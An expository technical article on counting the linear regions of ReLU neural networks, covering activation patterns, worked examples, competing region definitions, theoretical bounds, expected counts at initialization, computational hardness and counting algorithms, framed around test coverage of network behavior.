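# What counting a neural network's linear regions reveals about how well tests can cover its behavior

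## What are linear regions, and why might a tester count them?

A linear region of a neural network is a connected set of inputs, as large as possible, on which the network computes one affine function, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs) divide their input space into finitely many such regions. Theorists count them to measure how complicated a function a network can represent. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, trace this practice to two 2014 papers, one by Pascanu and colleagues and one by Montúfar and colleagues. Software testers might count regions because a region resembles a path through a program, and testers have long judged tests by how much of a program they run.

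### ReLU networks and activation patterns

A feedforward network passes an input through a series of layers. Each unit in a hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) takes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before and adds a constant, called its bias, to get a number z. A ReLU then outputs max(0, z). The unit is on when z is positive and off otherwise. The activation pattern of an input is the list of which hidden units are on and off when the network processes it.

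The pattern settles the arithmetic. A unit that is on passes z along unchanged, and a unit that is off passes zero, so with the pattern fixed every "max" drops out of the formula. For two hidden layers the output is

f(x) = W₃D₂(W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃

where the W's are matrices of weights, the b's are vectors of biases, and D₁ and D₂ are diagonal matrices with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Multiplying out gives f(x) = Tx + t for some matrix T and vector t, which is an affine function. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) writes out T and t for any number of layers.

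An activation region is the set of inputs that share one activation pattern. It is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove this for every ReLU network in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. With the pattern fixed, each unit's z is an affine function of the input, so requiring the unit to be on or off confines the input to a half-space, one side of a flat boundary. The activation region is the intersection of these half-spaces, and any intersection of half-spaces is convex.

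### A network with seven regions

For example, a network might have two inputs, x and y, and three hidden units: relu(x), relu(y) and relu(x + y − 1), where relu(z) means max(0, z). Its output is relu(x) + relu(y) − relu(x + y − 1). The units switch between off and on along the lines x = 0, y = 0 and x + y = 1, respectively. These lines cut the plane into seven pieces, the most that three lines can make. In the table, 1 means on and 0 means off, with the units in the same order.

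| Pattern | Where it holds | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | x ≤ 0, y ≤ 0 | 0 |
| 100 | x > 0, y ≤ 0, x + y ≤ 1 | x |
| 010 | x ≤ 0, y > 0, x + y ≤ 1 | y |
| 110 | x > 0, y > 0, x + y ≤ 1 | x + y |
| 101 | x > 0, y ≤ 0, x + y > 1 | 1 − y |
| 011 | x ≤ 0, y > 0, x + y > 1 | 1 − x |
| 111 | x > 0, y > 0, x + y > 1 | 1 |

Of the 2³ = 8 on/off patterns of three units, only 001, with the third unit on and the other two off, never occurs. It would need x ≤ 0 and y ≤ 0, which makes x + y at most 0, but also x + y > 1. Which pattern is impossible depends on how the lines are arranged. In the polyhedral survey's example, which also has three units and seven regions, the impossible pattern is the one with every unit off.

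The formulas for neighboring regions give the same output along the edge they share. For example, triangle 110 meets region 111 along x + y = 1, where their formulas, x + y and 1, are equal. The output therefore never jumps, though its slope changes from one region to the next. All seven affine functions differ, so every activation region in this network is also a linear region.

### Where the labels change

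A classifier turns the network's output into a label. For two labels, a threshold is enough. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2020) defines decision regions as the inputs whose output lies above the threshold and those whose output lies below it. If we treat each connected piece separately, a decision region is a connected set of inputs that receive the same label, and one label can have several regions. For example, in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* (2018), a small ReLU network with two inputs assigns its first class to two separate pieces of the plane, one with the second input below 1 and the other with it above 4.

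A decision region can include only part of a linear region. Suppose we classify an input as "yes" when the seven-region network's output exceeds ½. The "yes" region then contains all of 101, 011 and 111, and part of 100, 010 and 110. For example, the points (0.1, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.4) both lie in the triangle 110, where the output is x + y, so their outputs are 0.2 ("no") and 0.8 ("yes").

With more than two labels, the network usually has one output per label and predicts the label with the largest output. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) therefore distinguishes the linear region around an input from the part of that region where the network predicts a given label. Trained networks do have regions that contain more than one label. In *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018) looked for single-pixel changes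 to images of handwritten digits that would change the label but not the activation pattern. In one image of a 3, turning a single pixel black changed the network's answer to an 8.

### Six ways to count

Neighboring activation regions belong to the same linear region when the network computes the same affine function on both. If the third unit in the example has an output weight of zero, the network computes relu(x) + relu(y). The three lines still produce seven activation patterns, but the network now computes only four affine functions (0, x, y and x + y), each on one connected piece. Hanin and Rolnick note that such coincidences require special values of the weights and biases.

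They also describe a less fragile cause, in which all the units of a layer are off at once. For example, the combined output f of the original three units can feed a second hidden layer with a single unit, relu(f − 1.5), whose value is the new output. That unit is on only in two corners of the plane, one where x > 1.5 and y < −0.5 and the other where x < −0.5 and y > 1.5. Everywhere else the network returns zero. Each of the seven original regions has a part in this zero area, and those seven parts merge into one linear region. In each corner, the line x + y = 1 still separates two different affine functions. The network therefore has eleven activation regions but only five linear regions.

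The merged region is the whole plane with two quarter-planes removed, so it is not convex, although every activation region inside it is convex. At the lower right of the plane, its border is the line where the second-layer unit switches on. This line runs up x = 1.5 to (1.5, −0.5), then turns right along y = −0.5. The turning point lies on the first-layer line x + y = 1. Hanin and Rolnick call such borders "bent hyperplanes" and show that, for almost all weights and biases, they bend only where they meet the border of a unit in an earlier layer.

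Papers on the subject often say "linear region" for both things. Stargalla and colleagues sorted the literature and found six definitions in common use that do not always give the same number. Three of them matter most here:

- R1 counts activation regions, one for each pattern that at least one input produces.
- R2 counts only the activation regions with full dimension, which in a plane means the ones with some area.
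- R4 counts maximal open connected sets on which the network's function is affine. These are the linear regions defined at the start.

R3 is the smallest number of convex pieces, fitted together face to face, that can divide the input space so that the function is affine on each piece. R5 is defined like R4 but uses closed sets, and R6 counts all inputs with the same affine function as one region, even if they lie in separate places. Stargalla and colleagues prove that R6 ≤ R5 ≤ R4 ≤ R3 ≤ R2 ≤ R1 for every network. For the seven-region network, all six numbers are 7. For the version with the extra layer, R1 through R6 are 11, 11, 6, 5, 5 and 5.

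R1 is larger than R2 when some pattern occurs only on a set with no area. Stargalla and colleagues draw a network with six hidden units for which R1 is 7, R2 is 5 and R4 is 3. Its first layer contains both relu(y) and relu(−y), which are both off only on the line y = 0, and this accounts for the two extra patterns. A test input drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of landing on such a line, so R2 is usually more sensible than R1 for a tester. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*, likewise keep only the patterns that occur on full-dimensional pieces.

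Many papers identify a region with its activation pattern without further comment. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (2026), for example, treats each region as corresponding to a unique activation pattern. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) states this as an assumption and notes that it fails when a layer is entirely off. The shortcut often does little harm in practice, since Hanin and Rolnick prove that for generic weights most activation regions lie in different linear regions. But it can cause errors. Stargalla and colleagues point to a published algorithm that was meant to find the regions of R5 but does not, because it builds them by joining activation regions, and an R5 region is not always a union of activation regions. With a small change, the algorithm finds the regions of R4 instead.

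The choice of definition determines whether a test counts as covering a new region. In the network with the extra layer, seven tests could fall in seven different activation regions, yet the network would compute the same constant function, zero, in all of them.

### Test adequacy and the program path

Testing a program means running it on some inputs and checking the results against what the program ought to do. The possible inputs nearly always outnumber the tests that anyone can run, so testers need some way to decide when they have done enough. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) surveys ways to decide this and defines an adequacy criterion as a function that takes a program, its specification and a set of tests. The function may return true or false, which serves as a stopping rule, or a number between 0 and 1, which gives the degree of adequacy. The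 definition includes the specification because a test set is adequate only for some stated claim about behavior, and a stronger claim can require many more tests.

Many criteria refer to the structure of the code. Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. Branch coverage requires them to take every branch, so that each "if" goes both ways. Path coverage, by far the most demanding of the three, requires them to follow every execution path, which is a complete route from the program's entry to its exit. Ten independent "if" statements in a row have 20 branches but 1,024 paths, and a program with a loop can have infinitely many paths. Programs also contain infeasible paths, which no input can follow because their conditions contradict one another. The textbook chapter *Structural Testing* adds that testers usually use such criteria more to find out which tests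 to write next than to decide that they are finished.

These criteria reveal very little when applied to a neural network's code. The code consists mainly of matrix operations, and *TensorFuzz* (2018) points out that most of its branches depend on the sizes of the matrices and hardly at all on the input. Very different inputs will therefore often run the same lines and take the same branches. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) explains that what a network has learned is in its trained parameters rather than in its control flow.

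A ReLU computes max(0, z), which is the same as "if z > 0, return z, otherwise return 0". Gopinath and colleagues use this to translate a ReLU network into an ordinary program with one "if" for each unit. Each activation pattern then becomes a path through the program. In the seven-region network, the pattern 110 is the path that takes the first two branches and skips the third. An input follows this path exactly when x > 0, y > 0 and x + y ≤ 1, and the program then returns x + y. No input produces the pattern 001, so its path is infeasible.

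Symbolic execution runs a program on symbols in place of numbers. For each path through the program, it collects the conditions that lead down that path, which define the activation region, and the expression that the path computes, which is the affine function. *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) applies this to a small network trained on XOR, the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is. The path that the input (1, 0) follows has one unit on and one off, and its conditions reduce to x₁ > x₂.

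*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) compares a network's set of linear behaviors, its activation patterns, to a program's set of execution paths. An untested region then corresponds to a path that no test has executed, and a tester can score coverage as the fraction of regions reached. A tester who ran the seven-region network on (−1, −1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (¼, ¼) would reach four of the seven regions and test nothing on the far side of the line x + y = 1. Three more tests, one in each remaining region, would complete the set. Sun, Wu and colleagues consider it intractable to compute a test suite that covers every pattern in a network of practical size, because such networks have so many units, so they select a subset of patterns to cover.

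## How many regions can a network have, and how many should we expect?

For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the numbers of inputs and units determine the number of regions for almost any choice of weights. With more layers, the weights matter a great deal. A network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units each can have more than 44 million regions if its weights are chosen to produce many regions, but with random weights it has about 4,600.

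### One hidden layer

Each first-layer unit switches along a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension less than the input space, such as a line if the network has two inputs or a plane if it has three. To count the regions of a one-layer network, we therefore need the number of pieces, r(m, n), into which m hyperplanes cut an n-dimensional space.

Suppose m − 1 hyperplanes are in place and we add another. The new hyperplane is itself a space of n − 1 dimensions, and the old ones cut it into r(m − 1, n − 1) pieces. Each of these pieces splits one existing region in two, so

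r(m, n) = r(m − 1, n) + r(m − 1, n − 1).

This is the rule behind Pascal's triangle. Starting from a single region when there are no hyperplanes, it gives

r(m, n) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from m. For three lines in a plane, the sum is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7, as in the seven-region network. Zaslavsky published the general result in 1975, and Pascanu and colleagues applied it to ReLU networks in *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013).

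The formula holds for hyperplanes in general position, which for lines means that no two are parallel and no three meet at a point. Otherwise there are fewer regions. If the weights and biases are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, the hyperplanes are in general position with probability one, so for one layer the expected count equals the maximum.

If there are at least as many inputs as units (m ≤ n), the sum includes every C(m, i) and equals 2^m, so every on/off pattern occurs somewhere. If there are far more units than inputs, the last term dominates and the count is close to mⁿ/n!. For example, 96 units on two inputs give 4,657 regions (1 + 96 + 4,560), and the approximation gives 4,608 (96²/2).

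Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image, are an exception. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that these layers' hyperplanes are usually not in general position and derives a smaller exact count. For example, if 20 filters are applied to the same patch of nine pixels, their hyperplanes can divide the input space along only nine directions, however large the image is. They therefore make at most 431,910 regions, while 20 unrestricted units would make 2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

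### How depth multiplies regions

A second layer can reuse the work of the first by folding the input space. For example, a network with one input x can have two first-layer units, relu(x) and relu(x − 1), which the second layer combines into s = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 1). As x goes from 0 to 2, s rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. This folds the interval in half, so inputs such as 0.3 and 1.7 give the same s. A second-layer unit that switches at s = 0.5 therefore switches at both x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, creating two region boundaries.

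A third first-layer unit can add another fold, and p units can fold the strip into p thicknesses. The next layer can then fold the folded strip again, which multiplies the thicknesses. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, use this construction to prove a lower bound on the maximum. With n₀ inputs, they divide the units of each layer into n₀ equal groups and let each group fold one input coordinate. If the L hidden layers have widths n₁, …, n_L, each at least n₀, then some choice of weights gives at least

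⌊n₁/n₀⌋^n₀ × … × ⌊n_{L−1}/n₀⌋^n₀ × [C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, n₀)]

linear regions, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The last factor is the one-layer formula, because the final layer cuts the folded space without folding it further.

With two inputs and three layers of 32 units, each input gets 16 units per layer. The first layer folds a 16 × 16 grid of squares onto a single square, and the second layer does the same, so 256 × 256 = 65,536 small squares of the input space end up on top of one another. The 32 lines of the third layer cut each of these squares into 529 pieces, which makes 65,536 × 529 = 34,668,544 regions.

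*Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) improves the construction by getting one more fold from each group of units, provided that every layer has at least three units per input. This replaces each ⌊n/n₀⌋ with ⌊n/n₀⌋ + 1 and raises the example's region count to 17⁴ × 529 = 44,182,609.

### Limits on the maximum

The simplest upper limit for a network with N hidden units is 2^N, the number of possible on/off patterns. For 96 units this is about 7.9 × 10²⁸, far above what the example network can reach. Adding the layers one at a time gives a tighter limit. Within any region made by the earlier layers, the boundary of a new unit is straight, so a layer of 32 units can cut a region of the plane into at most 529 parts. Three layers therefore make at most 529³ = 148,035,889 regions.

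Serra and colleagues tighten this argument by keeping track of how much information gets through. If every first-layer unit is off in some region, the later layers receive a constant there and cannot divide it any further. If a single unit is on, all the later boundaries in that region are parallel. Their upper bound is the sum of the products

C(n₁, j₁) × C(n₂, j₂) × … × C(n_L, j_L)

over all whole numbers j₁, …, j_L for which each j_l is between 0 and the smallest of n₀, n_l and the differences n_k − j_k for the earlier layers k. In the 32-unit example the extra conditions never apply, and the bound is again 529³. They do matter when a layer is narrow, especially an early one. *Tight Asymptotic Bounds on the Maximum Number of Linear Regions* (2026), which deals with another type of network, still cites Serra and colleagues for the tighter bounds on deep ReLU networks.

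Serra and colleagues prove that, for a network with one input and at least three units in every layer, the maximum number of linear regions is exactly (n₁ + 1) × … × (n_L + 1), where nᵢ is the number of units in layer i. Three layers of 32 units can therefore divide the input line into 33³ = 35,937 intervals, while one layer of 96 units can make only 97.

Depth can also lower the maximum. If a network has at least as many inputs as units, a single layer of N units produces all 2^N patterns, and Serra and colleagues prove that dividing the same units into several equal layers always gives fewer regions. With 784 inputs, for example, two layers of 50 units can reach at most about 54% of the 2¹⁰⁰ regions that one layer of 100 produces.

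### Why random weights give far fewer

The minimum number of regions isn't informative, because a network whose weights and biases are all zero has only one. A network's count depends on its weights, so it helps to ask how many regions a typical network has. The usual starting point is a network at initialization, when its weights are random and still untrained.

Montúfar and colleagues point out that any sufficiently small change to a network's weights leaves at least as many linear regions as before, so random weights have some chance of reaching any achievable number. But the change can need to be very small. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, took a design by Telgarsky that makes a sawtooth with 2ᵏ teeth from 3k + 4 units, for example 1,024 teeth from 34 units. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases,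 most of the teeth disappeared.

A network with one input shows why this happens. For a unit at any depth, let u(x) be the weighted sum that reaches it before it adds its bias b. The unit switches wherever the graph of u crosses the horizontal line at height −b. On a given interval, the number of regions is at most one more than the total number of these crossings across all units.

For a unit to cross its line 100 times on an interval of length 1, u must swing up or down 100 times. If the swings are large, say between 0 and 1, the slope has to be around 100, which random weights rarely produce. If the slope is only about 1, each swing covers about 0.01, and a random bias rarely falls within that narrow range, as it must for the line to meet the graph.

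The argument can be made exact. If we add up the crossings over all possible heights of the line, the total equals the distance that u travels up and down, which is its average steepness times the length of the interval. So if the average steepness is at most C_grad and the probability density of the bias is never more than C_bias, the expected number of crossings per unit of length is at most C_grad × C_bias. For N units on an interval of length d,

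expected regions ≤ 1 + N × C_grad × C_bias × d.

The limit does not depend on the number of layers. A deep unit can cross its line many times and a first-layer unit only once, but the average number of crossings has the same limit for both. The folding construction exceeds this limit because each new layer of folds makes the slopes steeper.

### The expected-count theorem

Hanin and Rolnick conjectured a version of this result for any number of inputs, and proved it in their later paper on activation patterns. The theorem covers a network with n inputs, one output and N hidden units, and it makes these assumptions:

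- The weights have a continuous joint distribution, and no two connections share a weight.
- Any group of biases still has a continuous distribution once all the other weights and biases are known, and the density for k biases is at most C_bias^k.
- The gradient of each unit's weighted sum is moderate on average. At every input, the mean of its length raised to the power m is at most C_grad^m, for every m ≥ 1.

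Then there is a constant T, which depends only on C_grad and C_bias, such that in any sufficiently large cube of input space

expected activation regions per unit of volume ≤ (T·N)ⁿ/n!

when N ≥ n. When N ≤ n, the bound is 2^N. The power n appears because regions form in n directions at once. If a line meets on the order of N regions per unit of length, a unit of n-dimensional volume should contain on the order of Nⁿ.

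The ban on shared weights excludes convolutional layers. Hanin and Rolnick expect similar results for these layers but did not work out the details. C_grad can still depend on depth. For wide networks with standard initialization, they show that C_grad has a limit that depends only on the sum of 1/width over the layers. That sum is 3/32 in the example. Training could make either constant large, so the theorem alone does not show what happens to the count in a trained network, though the count changed little in their experiments.

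The theorem gives an upper bound on the number of regions in a cube, with an unspecified constant. Hanin and Rolnick argue heuristically that the average number in the whole input space is about Nⁿ/n!, the same as for a single layer of N units. Under standard initialization, the gradients of units in every layer have the same covariance, so a deep unit should cut any existing region about as many times as a first-layer unit would. For two inputs and three layers of 32 units, this predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 regions, and their networks with this architecture had about that many at initialization.

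| Two inputs, 96 hidden units | Regions | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| All on/off patterns | 7.9 × 10²⁸ | Upper limit, never reached here |
| Three layers of 32, upper bound (Serra and colleagues) | 148,035,889 | Theorem |
| Three layers of 32, best weights (Serra and colleagues) | at least 44,182,609 | Theorem |
| Three layers of 32, best weights (Montúfar and colleagues) | at least 34,668,544 | Theorem |
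| One layer of 96, almost any weights | 4,657 | Theorem |
| Three layers of 32, random weights (Hanin and Rolnick) | about 4,608 | Heuristic, confirmed by measurement |

The small difference between the last two rows comes from the approximation Nⁿ/n!, not from depth. Hanin and Rolnick suspect that depth instead affects how much the count varies between draws of the weights. A one-layer network has the same count for almost every draw, whereas a deeper network's count varies.

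They also prove that multiplying all the biases by the same number leaves the total number of regions unchanged, because it only enlarges or shrinks the whole pattern. The number of regions per unit of volume therefore depends on the scale of the biases, even though the total does not.

### Exact formulas at initialization

In *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs*, Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025) give more precise results for very wide networks with one input, standard random weights and nonzero random biases. A first-layer unit with weight w and bias b switches exactly once, at x = −b/w. They prove that a unit in any later layer also switches once on average over the whole line. Nearly all of these switches show up in the output, since a switch disappears only if no unit in the next layer passes it on, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ for a layer of n units. The expected number of regions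 is therefore close to N + 1, where N is the total number of hidden units. For three layers of 32 units, that would be about 97, compared with the maximum of 35,937.

Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, start from networks of finite width and find out where on the line the switches fall. The Kac–Rice formula gives the expected number of times that a random function crosses zero. If we fix the earlier layers, a new unit's z is a random function that is affine on each existing interval, so they can apply the formula to one interval at a time. The result is exact for any width, but it still depends on the random earlier layers. When the layers are wide, this dependence averages out, and the expected number of kinks (points where the output changes slope) between a and b is approximately

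Σ n_ℓ × [arctan(b/s_ℓ) − arctan(a/s_ℓ)]/π

summed over the layers ℓ, where n_ℓ is the width of the layer. The scale s_ℓ is √(A_ℓ/B_ℓ), where A_ℓ + B_ℓx² is the variance of z for a unit in layer ℓ at input x. These two numbers follow from the variance β of the biases and the variance γ of the weights, before scaling for width:

A₁ = β, B₁ = γ, A_ℓ = β + γA_{ℓ−1}/2, B_ℓ = γB_{ℓ−1}/2.

The arctangent formula is exact for one layer of any width. For more layers, it gives the leading term, and the error becomes negligible relative to N as the layers widen.

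Half of a layer's expected switches lie within s_ℓ of zero. Under standard initialization (γ = 2), s_ℓ grows in proportion to √ℓ, so the fourth layer's switches are spread twice as widely as the first layer's. Depth therefore affects the count on a fixed interval, even though it doesn't affect the total over the whole line. With β = γ = 1 and inputs between −1 and 1, a first-layer unit contributes ½ of a switch on average, a second-layer unit ⅓ and a third-layer unit about 0.23. On this interval, a single layer of 192 units therefore has an expected 97 regions, while three layers of 64 have about 69. Özkan and Hirsch simulated the three-layer network and measured 68.7 regions.

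With two or more inputs, the formula gives the expected size of the boundaries between regions, such as their total length in a plane, but that size does not determine the number of regions. For example, two lines across a square make four regions if they cross inside it and three if they are parallel, even when their total length is the same.

### What "few" means for images

The expected counts are small compared with the maximum for deep networks, but they still grow as the number of units to the power n, where n is the number of inputs. When units far outnumber inputs, doubling the units multiplies the expected count by 4 for a network with two inputs and by 2⁷⁸⁴, or about 10²³⁶, for one with 784 inputs.

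A grayscale image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs. On such images, a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, which is tiny by modern standards, has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) regions for almost any weights. Because there are more inputs than units, we can nearly always solve for an image that gives all 100 units any chosen values of z, so every on/off pattern occurs. A tester who ran a billion tests per second, each in a new region, would need about 40 trillion years to visit them all.

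This doesn't show how many of the regions contain realistic images. The solution for a given pattern may require pixels darker than black or brighter than white, and even with valid pixel values, nearly all possible images look like noise. Tiwari and Konidaris (2023), in *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning*, give the example of paintings of faces. Each image has more than three million pixel values, but realistic ones vary in far fewer ways, such as painting style, background and the shape of the nose. For illustration, they suppose there are ten such ways.

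If the realistic images filled a flat ten-dimensional slice of the 784-dimensional space, then by the one-layer formula the 100 hyperplanes would cut that slice into at most C(100, 0) + … + C(100, 10) regions, or about 1.9 × 10¹³. That is still too many to test one by one, but far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰, which is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Real images do not lie on a flat slice, and a curved surface can cross the same hyperplane repeatedly. For curved surfaces, Tiwari and Konidaris prove upper bounds on how densely region boundaries, and the intersections of several boundaries, fill the surface at initialization. The exponents in these bounds are at most the dimension of the surface, however many pixels the images have, but the bounds also contain constants that depend on the surface's shape, which is generally unknown for real images.

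## How are regions counted in a trained network?

Researchers can count every region of a trained network only if it is very small, with a few dozen hidden units or a handful of inputs. In larger networks, they count the regions along a line or on a plane through the input space, or estimate how densely region boundaries lie near the data.

### Why exact counting is hard

Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting regions is #P-hard ("sharp-P-hard") under all six definitions, even for networks with one hidden layer. #P is a class of counting problems in which a computer can quickly check any single candidate, such as counting the true/false settings of variables that make a logical formula true. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in #P. An algorithm is "fast" here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the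 input size. Most computer scientists believe that no #P-hard problem has a fast algorithm.

The one-layer formula gives the count immediately for almost any weights. The hard cases are the exceptions, in which the hyperplanes are not in general position. In one family of hard cases, every unit compares two inputs, as relu(x₁ − x₂) does. With three inputs and one unit for each pair, the planes x₁ = x₂, x₂ = x₃ and x₁ = x₃ make six regions, one for each way to rank the inputs. Three planes in general position would make eight. With many inputs and units for only some of the pairs, nobody knows a fast way to find the count. The formula also applies only to the whole input space, not to a box such as the set of images with pixel values between 0 and 1, because some of the hyperplanes may cross outside the box.

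With more layers, even a rough estimate of the number of regions can be hard to compute. Stargalla and colleagues show how to turn a logical formula with n variables into a network with n inputs and three hidden layers. The network has one linear region if no setting of the variables makes the formula true, and at least 2ⁿ + 1 if some setting does. A fast method that could tell these two numbers apart would solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. For two hidden layers, they prove a similar result with a somewhat smaller factor. These approximation results apply to definitions R3 to R6 but not to activation regions, which most of the methods below count.

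These are all worst-case results. They imply that no fast method works for every network unless widely held conjectures are false. Some method might still be fast for the networks that training produces, and Stargalla and colleagues suggest looking for one.

### Counting along a line

Along a straight segment, the z of each first-layer unit is an affine function of the position t, so the unit switches at most once. The switching points cut the segment into intervals. Within an interval the first layer's pattern stays the same, so the z of each second-layer unit is also affine there. We solve for the point where it equals zero and, if that point lies inside the interval, cut the interval there. Repeating this for each layer gives the exact count on the segment.

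For example, on the segment from (−1, 1) to (5, −1) in the seven-region network, x = −1 + 6t, y = 1 − 2t and x + y − 1 = 4t − 1, with t running from 0 to 1. The three units therefore switch at t = 1/6, 1/2 and 1/4, respectively.

| Interval of t | Pattern | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/6 | 010 | 1 − 2t |
| 1/6 to 1/4 | 110 | 4t |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 111 | 1 |
| 1/2 to 1 | 101 | 2t |

The segment meets four of the seven regions. Each interval belongs to a different activation region because the regions are convex, and a straight segment can't leave a convex set and come back.

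Adding a second-layer unit relu(f − 1.5), where f is the output in the table, creates one more boundary. The unit switches where f crosses 1.5. The formulas for f on the first and second intervals reach 1.5 at t = −1/4 and t = 3/8, each outside its own interval, and f is always 1 on the third. On the fourth, f = 2t reaches 1.5 at t = 3/4. The segment now meets five activation regions, but the new output is zero up to t = 3/4, so it has only two affine pieces.

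A common shortcut is to record the activation pattern at equally spaced points and count the different patterns, but this can miss short intervals. In the original seven-region network, the points t = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 have the patterns 010, 111, 101 and 101, so they miss the region 110.

Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, move from one boundary to the next instead of taking fixed steps. At each point, they use a single forward pass to compute how far ahead each unit would switch if the current pattern continued. The nearest switch is the next boundary, because no unit changes before it. They then cross this boundary and repeat the calculation.

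The walk needs one forward pass per region, which is little enough computation for image classifiers of moderate size. Gamba and colleagues ran it on an 8-layer network and on a narrow version of ResNet18, a standard 18-layer design. They used 1,024 closed paths, each joining eight slightly shifted copies of a training image. Each step must cover at least a millionth of the current segment, so the walk can miss regions shorter than that. About 2% of the regions they found were at or below this limit.

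### Why a slice does not give the full count

The same cutting procedure works on a plane, where it divides polygons instead of intervals. Two points with different activation patterns lie in different activation regions of the full input space, so the count on a line or plane is a lower bound on the total number of activation regions, but it can be far below the true number.

Counting regions along a line or plane can greatly understate the number in the full input space, partly because the full space has more dimensions. In a network with one layer of 100 units, a line meets at most 101 regions and a plane at most 5,051. These limits are the same for 3 inputs as for 784, but the full input space has 166,751 regions with 3 inputs and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ with 784.

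Raising the density of boundary crossings along lines to the power n, the number of inputs, doesn't give a reliable count of regions. By a standard result in geometry, the average number of boundaries that a random line crosses depends only on the boundaries' total size, which does not determine the number of regions. For example, 20 vertical lines divide a square into 21 strips, while 10 vertical and 10 horizontal lines divide it into 121 rectangles. In both cases, a random line through the square crosses 10 boundaries on average.

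A slice can even overcount linear regions. In the seven-region network with the extra unit, the segment from (1, −1.5) to (3, 0) starts where the output is zero, passes through a corner where it is positive, and returns to where it is zero. The two zero pieces look separate on the segment, but they belong to one linear region that goes around the corner.

The count also depends on the slice chosen. In the seven-region network, the segment from (−3, −1) to (−1, −3) lies within a single region. A count along paths between images therefore describes only those paths, and a tester needs a further argument to apply it to other inputs.

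### Cutting up the full input space

To find every region, a program can apply the cutting procedure in all dimensions at once. The algorithm in Wang's *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks* stores each convex piece as a list of inequalities and the affine function that holds on it. For each new layer, the algorithm intersects the pieces of the previous layer's units, combines their functions using the new weights, and cuts each piece where the result is zero. It discards empty pieces using linear programming, which can determine whether any point satisfies a list of linear inequalities.

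At the end, the algorithm joins neighboring pieces that have the same affine function, so it is one of the few methods that count linear regions as well as activation regions. In Wang's small worked example, seven activation regions merge into five linear regions. In principle, the algorithm finds every region, but it must store every piece, and the number of pieces can grow very quickly from layer to layer. Wang's main experiments used networks with 7 inputs and only 10 hidden units.

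*AffineLens* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead finds regions by moving from each one to its neighbors inside a bounded box. The program starts with the region around one point and uses linear programming to find which of that region's faces lead to another region in the box. It adds any new regions to a list of regions to check, then repeats the process for each until none are left. It then does the same for the next layer inside each region it found.

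The search can't leave out an isolated group of regions, because a chain of shared faces connects every pair. A straight segment joins any two points of a convex set without leaving it, and shifting the segment slightly makes it cross the boundaries one at a time. A solver with limited numerical precision could still miss an extremely thin region, and the program finds nothing outside the box.

Wei and colleagues define a region as a maximal connected set on which the network computes one affine function. Their algorithm does not merge neighboring regions that share a function, so it counts full-dimensional activation regions (R2 in the earlier list). The table compares their counts for trained networks with one layer of 64 units to the one-layer formula. The counts cover only the box where every input lies between −1 and 1, while the formula covers the whole input space.

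| Inputs | Regions in the box | Regions in the whole space, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 742 | 2,081 |
| 3 | 15,800 | 43,745 |
| 4 | 188,312 | 679,121 |
| 5 | 2,149,855 | 8,303,633 |

Each extra input multiplied the count in the box by more than 11. Among the deep networks in their tables with more than two inputs, the largest had 4 inputs and four layers of 32 units, and they found 2,294,901 regions for it. In the worst case, the number of linear programs grows like L × d^(nL+1) for L layers of width d and n inputs. For convolutional image classifiers, Wei and colleagues counted regions only on planes, varying two randomly chosen inputs.

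### Searching for activation patterns

A network with few units but many inputs calls for a different approach, which is to search through the on/off patterns. Serra and colleagues describe the network to a mixed-integer solver, a program that handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unit gets a switch s, which is 0 or 1, and two nonnegative variables, h and g, that satisfy

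z = h − g, h ≤ M·s, g ≤ M·(1 − s)

where M is a large constant. If s = 1, then g must be 0, so h = z and the unit is on. If s = 0, then h must be 0 and z cannot be positive, so the unit is off. An additional condition ensures that every unit with s = 1 has a strictly positive output.

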